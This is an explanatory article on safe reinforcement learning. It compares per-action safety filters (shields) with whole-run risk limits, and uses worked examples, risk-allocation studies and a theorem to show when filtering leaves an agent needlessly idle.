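# Filtering unsafe actions one at a time versus making the whole policy safe: why action filters can leave an agent doing nothing

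## Policies, rewards and filters that reject actions

An action filter checks each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out, and rejects or replaces those it rates as too risky. Engineers use these filters on drones, robots, cars and agents built on language models, and call them shields, safety filters or guardrails depending on the field. Filters are attractive because engineers can add one without understanding or retraining the agent, as long as every action passes through it. But a filter can reject every useful action, in which case the agent waits, causing no harm but achieving nothing.

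The main alternative to filtering single actions is to apply the safety requirement to the agent's overall behaviour, or to a whole run. Whether this helps depends on why the filtered agent was idle. The filter may apply a limit that ignores how risk adds up over a run. It may overestimate the risk, or be unable to plan a detour around what it blocks. Or the agent may have learned its behaviour as if no filter existed. The agent stands still in all of these cases, but they need different fixes. Telling them apart requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

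### States, actions and return

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential choice. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

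Suppose a household robot has to carry a full cup of tea from the kitchen to a desk. The state is the robot's position and whether the cup is still full. At each step the robot can hurry, walk slowly or wait. Hurrying covers all the remaining distance in one step but has a 10% chance of spilling the tea, which ends the run. Walking slowly takes three steps and never spills. Only delivery earns a reward, which is 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

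A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The return is the total discounted reward over a run. Because both the policy and the world involve chance, one compares policies by their expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\cdots \;\big|\; \pi\,\big]$$

Here R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ the reward for the second, and so on, and 𝔼 is the average over the runs that π can produce, weighted by their probabilities. A robot that always hurries has J = 0.9 × 10 = 9, where 0.9 is its chance of arriving with the tea. One that always walks slowly collects its reward on the third step, so J = 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. One that always waits has J = 0. Judged by return alone, the hurrying policy is the best of the three, even though it sometimes spills the tea.

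### The filter as a yes-or-no function

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, give a compact definition. A filter is a function F(s, a) that equals 1 if action a is acceptable in state s and 0 if it is not. Applying it to a policy π produces the filtered policy

$$\pi_F(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi(a\mid s)\,F(s,a)}{Z(s)} & \text{if } F \text{ accepts at least one action in } s,\\[2ex] \pi_{\text{default}}(a\mid s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

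where $Z(s)=\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)F(s,a')$ is the total probability that the original policy gave to accepted actions. Rejected actions drop to zero, and dividing by Z scales up the rest until they sum to one again.

If the tea robot's policy is to hurry with probability 0.5, walk slowly with 0.3 and wait with 0.2, and the filter rejects hurrying, then Z is 0.5. The filtered policy walks slowly with probability 0.6 and waits with 0.4. Both probabilities double because the probability of hurrying is redistributed in proportion to the original probabilities of the remaining actions. If the same probabilities hold at every point on the way, the expected return is about 6.7, whereas a robot that always walked slowly would get 8.1 under the same filter. The filter only removes actions, so the robot still has to learn how best to use the remaining ones.

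A system need not compute Z at all. It can draw actions from the policy until the filter accepts one, a procedure called rejection sampling, and the result has the same distribution. For an accepted action a to come out on the n-th draw, the first n − 1 draws must all fail, each with probability 1 − Z, and the n-th must produce a. Adding up over all n gives a geometric series:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-Z)^{n-1}\,\pi(a\mid s)\,F(s,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,F(s,a)}{Z}$$

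Vats (2020), in the simulation lecture notes *MTH 511a*, proves the general version and shows that the number of draws follows a geometric distribution. Here its mean is 1/Z, which is two draws for the tea robot but a hundred if the accepted actions have only one per cent of the policy's probability. Partly for this reason, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure very inefficient.

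The filter may accept some actions, but if the policy gives them all zero probability, then Z is zero and the drawing never ends. A system that caps the number of draws will fall back on its default, even though an acceptable action exists.

The default action is what the agent does when the filter rejects every action in the set. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article that uses a delivery drone as its running example, lists braking, landing, and taking the least risky action available. Waiting and ending the task are other common choices. If the default is waiting and waiting belongs to the set, the agent waits only when the filter has rejected waiting too. In effect, the designer exempts the default from the check and assumes that it is safe.

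### Two maximisation problems

What the designer wants is the policy with the highest return among all policies that meet the safety requirement. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, state a strict form of this: maximise expected return, subject to a probability of exactly one that the agent never enters a failure state. Other requirements allow a small chance of harm. Whichever applies, write Π_safe for the set of policies that satisfy it. The designer's problem is then

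$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{safe}}}J(\pi),$$

and its solution is the best safe policy. A filtered agent faces a different problem. It can only maximise J over Π_F, the policies that a given filter lets through. If the requirement is that the tea robot must never spill, the two problems compare as follows.

| Situation | Best safe policy | Best policy the filter lets through | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
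| Dry floor; the filter rejects hurrying | Walk slowly, J = 8.1 | Walk slowly, J = 8.1 | 0 |
| Dry floor; the filter rejects all movement with a full cup | Walk slowly, J = 8.1 | Wait, J = 0 | 8.1 |
| Wet floor, where slow walking can spill too; the filter rejects all movement with a full cup | Wait, J = 0 | Wait, J = 0 | 0 |

In the second situation, waiting is the best the agent can do with the filter in place, so more training or a better learning algorithm would only make the robot wait more reliably. This is needless inaction, meaning that the agent does nothing although some policy meets the safety requirement and earns more reward. The lost reward is the difference between the most that a policy meeting the requirement can earn and what the agent earns by waiting.

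On the wet floor the robot also does nothing, but replacing the filter wouldn't help, because no policy there is both safe and rewarding. The only remedies are to change the environment, for example by drying the floor, or to relax the safety requirement. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends relaxing the requirement, where possible, when no safe action exists, and Yang and colleagues settle in such cases for a policy that is as safe as possible. An observer who sees only a motionless robot can't tell whether the filter is too strict or no safe and rewarding policy exists. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of the policies the filter excluded, so a high rejection rate on its own is weak evidence that a filter is too strict.

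Gaps of the second kind arise easily. Oh and colleagues observe that confining an agent to an overly restrictive safe region can keep it from collecting reward, and Shperberg and colleagues warn that errors in a filter can rule out the best safe actions. Their filter stores every action that has led to catastrophe, and they discuss saving memory by keeping the list in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports one that was never stored. An agent with such a filter would never repeat a recorded mistake, but it would also lose some harmless actions to false matches unrelated to their risk.

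A lax filter may let through policies that break the requirement, and then the second optimum can exceed the first. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a task with a ten per cent limit on the chance of harm within four steps and one risky action that the agent can take once without exceeding the limit. A filter that permits this action whenever a safe continuation exists will permit it at every step, and an agent that takes it each time will exceed the limit. A filter that never permits the action would work in that task, but according to the article, the same rule in general leads to states where every action is blocked even though safe policies exist. The gap therefore measures inaction fairly only if the filter enforces the requirement.

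### Safety and liveness

Long before anyone filtered a learning agent's actions, computer scientists encountered requirements that a program can satisfy by doing nothing. Mutual exclusion, a standard requirement for programs that run several processes at once, allows only one process at a time to execute certain parts of the code, called critical sections. Lamport notes in *Session 9 Liveness* that an algorithm satisfies this requirement trivially if no process ever enters its critical section.

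*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the underlying distinction precise. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If an execution violates it, the bad thing occurs within some finite opening stretch, and no continuation can repair it. "The robot never spills the tea" is a safety property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and every finite opening stretch has some continuation that satisfies it. "The robot eventually delivers the tea" is a liveness property, because however long the robot has stood in the kitchen, it might still set off at the next step. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

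This distinction explains much of why filters can leave an agent idle. A filter has only a finite history and a proposed next action to check. That can be enough to catch a safety violation before it occurs, but never enough to detect that a liveness property has failed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a partial remedy, in which a filter keeps a drone out of states from which it can no longer reach its destination, for example by not letting it drain its battery. Making the drone fly there is harder, because whenever the filter intervenes, the drone might have been about to go on its own. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, address the same problem in robot control, where a filter can keep a system inside its safe region while the system gets stuck at the region's edge.

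An agent that halts usually satisfies its safety properties, but there are two kinds of exception. The first follows from the formal definition of a safety property. Lamport points out that "something happens in less than a billion years" is a safety property, because a finite observation can refute it. By the same reasoning, a rule that a drone must reach its target within 30 minutes is a safety property, and a drone that hovers for 31 minutes has violated it. A designer can therefore use a safety property to forbid idleness by adding a deadline, but the filter must then look far enough ahead to determine which actions still leave time to meet it.

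The other exception is a physical agent, for which stopping can itself be dangerous. On 1 March 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi stood across a road in Austin, Texas, and temporarily blocked emergency personnel on their way to a mass shooting (Land Line, *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting*, 2026). A police officer eventually moved it. In July, the US road-safety regulator said it had identified a pattern of such interference and demanded a solution from manufacturers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). Whatever made the Austin car stop, stopping would have been a poor default action there. In an MDP, waiting is an action with its own probabilities of what happens next, so its risk needs to be estimated like that of any other action.

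### Two meanings of "policy-level" safety

Writers who propose to make the policy safe, as opposed to its single actions, mean one of two quite different things.

Some mean changing the probabilities of actions within each state. Yang and colleagues use the phrase this way. They assume an estimate P(safe|s, a) of how likely each action is to be safe, and multiply each action's original probability by it before renormalising:

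$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes the same formula as conditioning the original policy on safety. For the tea robot on a dry floor, the formula lowers the probability of hurrying only from 0.5 to about 0.47, which doesn't meet a requirement never to spill. If every estimate is either 0 or 1, the formula gives the filtered policy described earlier. Policy-level safety in this sense is a softer version of the action filter, and it also works on one state at a time.

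Others mean a limit on the risk or cost of the whole run. The usual formal setting is the constrained MDP, which has one or more cost functions as well as a reward. The agent maximises expected return while keeping each expected total cost below a set limit. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with limits that must hold at every step, such as a cap on a robot arm's torque.

A limit on the whole run can allow a risky action some of the time, which a yes-or-no filter cannot do. If the tea robot may spill on at most five per cent of its trips, it can toss a coin in the kitchen and hurry only on heads, for an expected return of 8.55. A filter with a per-action limit of five per cent always rejects hurrying, which leaves an expected return of 8.1. A filter with a limit of ten per cent always accepts it, and a robot that always hurries spills twice as often as allowed.

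Whole-run limits also have faults. Oh and colleagues object that a limit on expected cost still permits rare catastrophes on individual runs. Such limits can also leave an agent idle. Shperberg and colleagues note that a low enough threshold makes agents avoid all mistakes, for instance by not moving, and so earn little reward. That inaction isn't needless by the definition above, because standing still is then the best policy the limit allows, so any objection has to be to the limit itself.

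Filtering actions one at a time and making the whole policy safe are equivalent when failure must have probability zero. A policy meets this requirement exactly when every action it might take leaves the agent in a state from which it can still avoid failure forever, and a filter can check this for each action separately. The two approaches are no longer equivalent when the requirement allows some risk, because small risks add up over the steps of a run.

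## A worked example: crossing a road under two kinds of risk limit

Suppose a delivery robot has 25 steps. At each step it can wait, which earns nothing and carries no risk, or cross a road to make a delivery. Each crossing has a 2% chance of an accident that ends the run, and earns a reward of 10 if the robot survives it. There is no discounting. The designer accepts a 5% chance of an accident over the whole run.

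### One limit for every crossing

Every crossing carries the same risk, so a filter with a per-action limit has to accept all of them or none. If the limit is below 2%, the robot waits 25 times and its return is 0. If the limit is 2% or more, the filter never intervenes, and a robot that maximises its return crosses at every step. It then has an accident with probability 1 − 0.98²⁵, or 39.7%, which is almost eight times the acceptable risk. Its expected return is

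$$\sum_{k=1}^{25}10\times 0.98^{k}=490\,(1-0.98^{25})\approx 194.$$

A per-action limit either allows every crossing or blocks them all. Giving the filter a count of the robot's earlier crossings wouldn't change this, because the third crossing is exactly as dangerous as the first.

The obvious way to turn a whole-run limit into a per-action limit is to divide it by the number of steps. Here that gives 5% / 25 = 0.2% per step. One crossing carries ten times that risk, so the robot never moves.

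### One limit for the whole run

A robot that crosses twice and then waits has an accident with probability 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%, and its expected return is 9.8 + 9.604, or about 19.4. A third crossing would raise the risk to 5.88%. If the robot instead attempts a third crossing with probability 0.54 after surviving the first two, the total risk is 5% and the expected return is 24.5.

No policy within the limit does better. Let N be the number of crossings the robot attempts. Each attempt adds 0.02 to the probability of an accident and 9.8 to the expected return, so

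$$\text{risk}=0.02\,\mathbb{E}[N],\qquad J=9.8\,\mathbb{E}[N]=490\times\text{risk}.$$

A 5% limit therefore allows 2.5 attempts on average, for a return of 24.5. The frozen robot loses this return through needless inaction. The loss is not 194, because the robot earns that much only by taking eight times the permitted risk.

| Rule | Crossings attempted | Risk over the run | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
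| Per-action limit below 2%, including the equal split of 0.2% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Per-action limit of 2% or more | Up to 25 | 39.7% | 194 |
| Whole-run limit of 5%, no randomising | Up to 2 | 3.96% | 19.4 |
| Whole-run limit of 5%, third crossing left to chance | Up to 3 | 5% | 24.5 |

To stop after two or three crossings, the robot has to remember how often it has crossed. The road looks the same each time, so a fixed rule based only on the road would make it cross always or never. In this simple example, the robot could instead use a clock and cross only at the first two steps, or cross with a probability of about 10% at every step, which also gives a risk of 5% and a return of 24.5. These alternatives work less well if the robot can't know in advance when the road will be open or how much reward a delivery will bring. Some methods carry a risk budget through the run and keep track of how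 much is left instead of counting crossings.

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) derives the general form of the best policy for such problems when the run has a fixed length. The best policy needs at most two deterministic policies, and a random draw before the start decides which one the agent follows. Each chooses actions based on the current state, the time step and a bit that records whether the run has been safe so far. In the road example, the robot would draw a plan of three crossings with probability 0.54 and a plan of two otherwise. It doesn't need the bit, because an accident ends the run.

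### Why equal division is safe but wasteful

Write p_t for the probability of an accident at step t, given that none has happened before. Over T steps,

$$\text{risk}=1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t.$$

The left-hand side is the product formula. The inequality holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a result called the union bound or Boole's inequality. The bound is 4% for two crossings, where the true figure is 3.96%, and 50% for 25 crossings, where the true figure is 39.7%.

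This bound makes equal division safe, because if no step's risk exceeds 1/T of the limit, the sum can't exceed the limit. The bound causes little of the waste here, since the exact product formula would raise the allowance per step only from 0.2% to 0.205%. The robot freezes because unused allowance can't carry over to later steps, and because a yes-or-no filter can't approve crossing with a probability of one tenth.

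The same equal split works much better when it limits the policy at each step instead of the action. A robot that crosses with probability 10% runs a 0.2% risk at that step, which is the limit the split sets. Over 25 steps, its total risk is 4.9% and its expected return is 23.9, close to the best possible.

That works only because all crossings have the same reward. Suppose the crossings at steps 10 and 20 are worth 50 and the others are still worth 10. The robot that crosses with probability 10% at every step now earns about 31.5. A robot that waits for the two crossings worth 50, then attempts one worth 10 with probability 54%, earns about 102 at a total risk of 5%. When rewards differ this much, dividing the risk equally between steps loses much of the possible reward, even without a filter.

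### Dividing the risk unevenly

Engineers who plan paths for vehicles have studied this problem as risk allocation. A chance constraint limits the probability of breaking some condition. A joint chance constraint covers the whole run, and individual ones cover single steps. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits Prékopa (1999) with the mathematical step from a joint constraint to individual ones, and compares allocating risk to dividing up a scarce resource.

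Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, introduced the idea with the example of a racing car. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but almost none on a straight, so a good driver takes the risk at the corner. Their algorithm starts by giving each step an equal share of the risk and computes the best path within those limits. At some steps the path runs as close to the obstacle as the share permits, and at others it uses only part of the share. The algorithm takes back some of the unused risk, divides it among the steps that had reached their limit, and plans again. No round can make the plan worse, because the previous path still satisfies the new limits.

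They tested it in simulation on an underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor and gets better data the closer it flies. The plan had 20 steps and a 5% limit on the chance of hitting the bottom. An older method, which splits that limit equally among the steps, kept the vehicle at an average height of 99.3 metres, with a collision risk below 0.001%. The new algorithm lowered the average to 55.2 metres, with a risk of 3.7%. A second paper, Ono and Williams's *Iterative Risk Allocation*, compared the two methods on 237 random control problems, again with a 5% limit. The new algorithm reduced the average cost from 0.350 to 0.091.

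These comparisons overstate the benefit of dividing the risk unevenly, because the older method also bounds the total risk much more loosely than the union bound does. Vitus and Tomlin, in *On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in Chance Constrained Control*, separated the two effects on a path-planning task with a 15% limit. The older method was so conservative that the vehicle had to take a worse route, giving an objective value of 0.186 (lower is better). Under the union bound, equal shares gave 0.146 and optimised shares gave 0.116, about a fifth lower.

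Vitus and Tomlin also tried a simpler method, which kept the shares equal but raised them all until the plan's actual risk, as measured by the union bound, reached 15%. This lowered the cost to 0.120, so most of the waste in their task came from unused risk, and little came from keeping the shares equal. The method doesn't work for the road crossing. A vehicle can pass slightly closer to an obstacle for slightly more risk, but raising the robot's equal share changes nothing until it reaches 2%, and then permits all 25 crossings.

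Optimising how a risk limit is shared out sometimes helps only a little. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, planned the docking of two spacecraft in 15 steps with a 3% risk limit. With equal shares the real risk was only 1.23%, and with optimised shares it was 2.998%, yet the planning objective improved only slightly. Unused risk is a loss only if the agent could have used it to improve the plan.

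A badly chosen uneven split can be worse than an equal one. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) splits one risk budget in three ways over the steps of a simple control problem, where a larger control input means a less cautious plan. Shares that grow over time allow an average input of 0.349, equal shares allow 0.333, and shrinking shares allow only 0.237.

*Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) still divides part of its risk budget equally because this keeps the optimisation problem small and easy to solve, though it acknowledges that equal division is conservative. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, object that a fixed division gives a vehicle the same risk allowance whether an obstacle is near or far. Their planner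 chooses new shares at every decision, along with the rule for correcting disturbances. In a test with one obstacle, its fastest version took about a third of a second per decision, compared with almost four minutes for trying every correction rule in turn.

All these methods except the older one rely on the union bound, which makes an agent only slightly too cautious when the limit is strict. In the road example, a robot that kept the sum of its crossing risks to 5% would attempt the third crossing with probability 0.5 instead of 0.54. With a loose limit, the union bound can make an agent far too cautious. Schmid and colleagues simulated a fishery that had to keep its stock above a critical level for 100 steps with a probability of at least 75%. A planner using the union bound would have found no acceptable policy, although one existed that caught 130 units of fish. A whole-run limit can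 therefore also cause needless inaction if the planner overestimates the total risk.

Schmid and colleagues also warn that the best policy under a whole-run limit may take risks on purpose. Their policy tried to catch whatever fish remained once the stock was in serious danger. The road robot likewise uses its whole 5%, because each additional bit of risk adds the same amount of reward. Designers should expect the agent to use all the risk such a limit allows, and should choose a limit that is acceptable if it does.

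### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes the 2% figure is correct. If the true figure were 3%, two crossings would carry a risk of 5.9% and break the limit. Overestimating the risk can keep a robot still when it has good reason to move.

The example also assumes that waiting carries no risk. Suppose each step of waiting carried a 0.1% risk, perhaps because the robot stands where cars turn. Two crossings and 23 waits would add up to 6.1%, so the safety requirement would allow only one crossing. At 0.3% per wait, a robot that never crossed would have an accident in 7.2% of runs, so it would break the safety requirement as well as earn nothing.

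Finally, the accidents are independent, so surviving one crossing doesn't change the risk of the next. Suppose instead that the only cause of accidents is a faulty sensor, which 2% of robots have and which always causes an accident at the first crossing. A robot that survives its first crossing can then make the other 24 without risk. Crossing at every step has a total risk of 2% and an expected return of 245, so a robot that stopped after two crossings would give up most of its reward without lowering its risk. It would still be safe, because the union bound holds even when accidents are not independent, so two crossings with a 2% risk each have a total risk of at most 4%.

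## Shields built by formal verification, and a proof that filtering need not cost reward

The per-action limit failed in the road example because small risks add up over a run. If an accident must never happen, no risk is allowed, and a designer can work out exactly which actions to block. Researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification, build such filters and call them shields.

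### From a rule and a model to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save heating energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second can flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

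The designer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Three of the tank's four rules are

$$G(\text{level}>0),\qquad G(\text{level}<100),\qquad G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big).$$

The third rule requires a valve that is open now and closed at the next step to stay closed for the two steps after that. The remaining rule likewise requires a valve that opens to stay open for two more steps.

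The designer also supplies an abstract model, a simplified description of the environment with finitely many states. The model must include everything the real environment can do, and it may also include things the real environment can't do. It doesn't need rewards or exact probabilities.

An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes any move the model permits and the agent responds. It looks for the states from which the agent can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that works backwards. The algorithm marks every state that breaks a rule, then marks every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state, and repeats the second step until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if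 all its possible next states lie in that region.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none flow out.

Every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the agent inside it. So if the model is right and the run starts in the region, the shield always allows at least one action, although the only one allowed may be to wait. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only when, in some environment that fits the model and all observations so far, a violation could later occur whatever the agent did next.

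That makes the shield permissive relative to its model, but the model may overstate the real danger. If the real pipe never delivered more than 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe, but a shield built on the 2-litre figure would still block it. A coarse model can therefore make a shield too strict even when the proof is correct.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions to a post-posed shield, which carries out the highest-ranked safe one. When the shield rejects an action, the designer can give the agent either a punishment or the reward that the replacement earned. Under either scheme, the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

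This choice can affect the return even when the shield stays the same. In one experiment, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while another robot circled the centre. Of the shielded learners, only the one that ranked three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones found the best path. The others settled on worse paths, although the shield allowed the best one. A low return behind a filter therefore does not prove that the filter is too strict. In the water tank experiment, learners with and without a shield reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

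### The perfect-filter theorem

Alshiekh and colleagues showed that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges behind a shield, provided the way the shield replaces actions doesn't change over time, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. Convergence alone doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is as good as the best safe policy, but Oh and colleagues proved that it is when the filter blocks as little as possible.

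The setting is the safety-critical MDP, an ordinary MDP with a set of failure states that the agent must avoid with probability one. A set of states is safe if it contains no failure state and every state in it has an action that cannot lead outside it, so the agent can always stay inside. The largest safe set, written Ω\*, plays the same role as the winning region. From any state outside Ω\*, every policy has some chance of failing. If a policy could avoid failure with certainty from such a state, adding the states it visits to Ω\* would give a larger safe set, which contradicts the definition of Ω\*.

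The safe actions in a state s of Ω\* are those that cannot lead out of the set:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a : \text{every possible next state after } a \text{ in } s \text{ lies in } \Omega^*\}.$$

A perfect filter φ takes a proposed action and returns the action the agent carries out. If the proposed action is safe, φ returns it unchanged. Otherwise, φ returns some safe action.

Suppose an agent learns with a perfect filter and achieves a return within ε of the highest possible in the filtered environment. By the theorem, the same policy run through the same filter never fails and achieves a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

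The proof compares the best filtered return with the best safe return in both directions. It first shows that the best filtered return is at least as high. A policy that never fails uses only safe actions, because any other action could take the agent out of Ω\*, where every policy has a positive probability of failing. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so this policy earns the same return with the filter as without it.

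Now take any policy at all and run it through the filter. The agent carries out only safe actions, so the result is itself a policy that never fails, and it can't earn more than the best safe policy. Writing φ∘π for the policy π run through the filter, this gives

$$\max_{\pi}J(\phi\circ\pi)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{safe}}}J(\pi).$$

Oh and colleagues reach the same equality through the Bellman equation, which defines a state's value as the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any available action offers. With the filter, the available actions are the possible outputs of φ, and without it they are the safe actions. These sets are the same, so the two equations have the same solution.

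Which safe action the filter substitutes doesn't affect the optimum, because the agent can learn to propose any other safe action itself. The substitute can still affect how fast the agent learns.

### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the result in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks for research on safe learning. In the Goal task, a small car had to reach a fixed target without touching any of four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall.

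Exact methods for finding the largest safe set don't scale beyond six continuous state variables, and the car's observations had 40 or more, so the researchers couldn't build a perfect filter. Instead, they trained a neural network to estimate which states were safe, along with a fallback policy for avoiding collisions, and built two filters from them.

The value-based filter uses only the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car safely slows almost to a stop. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, so a successful simulation shows that the car can still reach safety after the proposed action.

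The car learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, under each filter. The baselines were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the run, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of a run. Each method was trained with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
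|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | None | Level with plain SAC | Highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | Some, but fewer than plain SAC or CPO | Level with plain SAC | Level with plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | Level with both filters | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Lower; level after longer training | Very little; level with plain SAC after longer training |

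On Circle, the rollout-based filter also made learning much faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered car often touches the wall when it tries to drive fast around the circle, so blocking those attempts leaves more experience of useful driving. On Goal, the direct route was often clear, so the filter had less to block.

The results are good evidence that an approximate filter can be permissive enough in practice. They don't measure the gap in the theorem directly, because nobody knows the best safe return in these tasks and the comparison methods may fall short of it too. The filters' fallback policy took two million training steps, twenty times the number allotted to the Goal task, and the comparison counts only the steps and violations from the task training that followed.

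### What the theorem needs

The theorem depends on the filter using the largest safe set. Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a kitchen to a desk, and the only route passes through a hall with an open staircase. Falling down the stairs is the only failure, and the robot always moves as commanded. Reaching the desk takes two steps and gives a reward of 10, with a discount factor of 0.9.

The largest safe set contains the kitchen, the hall and the desk. A cautious engineer might require the robot to stay at least two moves away from the stairs, which rules out the hall. The robot can also stay in this smaller set forever by waiting, so the stricter filter is just as safe and always leaves the robot an allowed action.

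| Where the filter lets the robot be | Moves it blocks | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, hall and desk | From the hall to the stairs | 9 |
| Kitchen and desk | Into the hall | 0 |
| Kitchen, desk and a garden that offers a four-step route | Into the hall | 7.3 |

The stricter filter removes one of the three safe states, and the robot loses all of its reward because it can no longer reach the desk, which is still in the safe set. If the robot can detour through the garden, the same filter reduces the reward by only 1.7. So the loss depends on whether every rewarding route passes through the excluded states, and hardly at all on how many states are excluded.

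The filter must also stay in place after training. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of removing it in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, using a shield that blocked moves with more than a 1% risk of collision. When both agents played without the shield, the one trained without it won 870 of 1,000 games and the one trained with it won only 698. When both played with the shield, they won 913 and 906 respectively.

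The shielded agent had never experienced the collisions that would have taught it which moves to avoid. Penalizing it for each blocked move during training helped only partly, raising its wins without the shield to 776. The theorem doesn't cover the opposite case either, in which an agent trains without the filter and is deployed with it.

Finally, the theorem requires safety with certainty. If the robot had one chance in a thousand of slipping down the stairs each time it entered the hall, the largest safe set would shrink to the kitchen and the desk. Without the garden route, a perfect filter would keep the robot in the kitchen. The theorem would still hold, because the best policy with no risk also stays in the kitchen and earns nothing. Similarly, a perfect filter would never let the delivery robot cross its road.

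So the theorem guarantees the return of the best safe policy, but that return may be zero. Many real systems can't rule out failure completely. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of sensors that occasionally fail, where a model in which they never fail is too optimistic and one in which they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

### Shields that allow some risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses computed probabilities to decide whether to block an action. In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes. Könighofer and colleagues build on this method but compute the shield while the agent is running, in the time between decisions.

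For each available action a, the shield computes v(a), the probability of breaking the safety rule within the next h steps if the agent takes a now and then acts as safely as it can. The number of steps must be limited because, over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does.

An absolute threshold λ allows the actions with v(a) ≤ λ. In some states no action may qualify, and Könighofer and colleagues then let the agent take the safest one available. A relative threshold δ, between 0 and 1, compares each action with the safest:

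$$a \text{ is allowed if}\quad \delta\, v(a)\le v_{\min},\qquad v_{\min}=\min_{a'}v(a').$$

With δ = 1 only the safest action passes, and with δ = 0.5 any action with up to twice the minimum risk passes. A relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one action, because δ·v_min can't exceed v_min and so the safest action always passes.

However, the action it leaves may be useless. In the earlier road example, waiting has no risk, so v_min is 0. Each crossing has a 2% risk, and 0.02δ is greater than 0 for every positive δ, so the shield blocks every crossing no matter how lenient the designer tries to make it. Whenever a completely safe action exists, this rule blocks every action that carries any risk.

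A relative threshold does not necessarily limit the total risk either. Suppose each step of waiting on the road carried a 1% risk. With δ = 0.5, the shield would allow crossing at every step, and a robot that crossed 25 times would have a 39.7% chance of an accident. Even the safest policy would have a 22.2% chance. In this example, the shield limits how much riskier each action can be than the safest one, but does not limit the total risk over the run.

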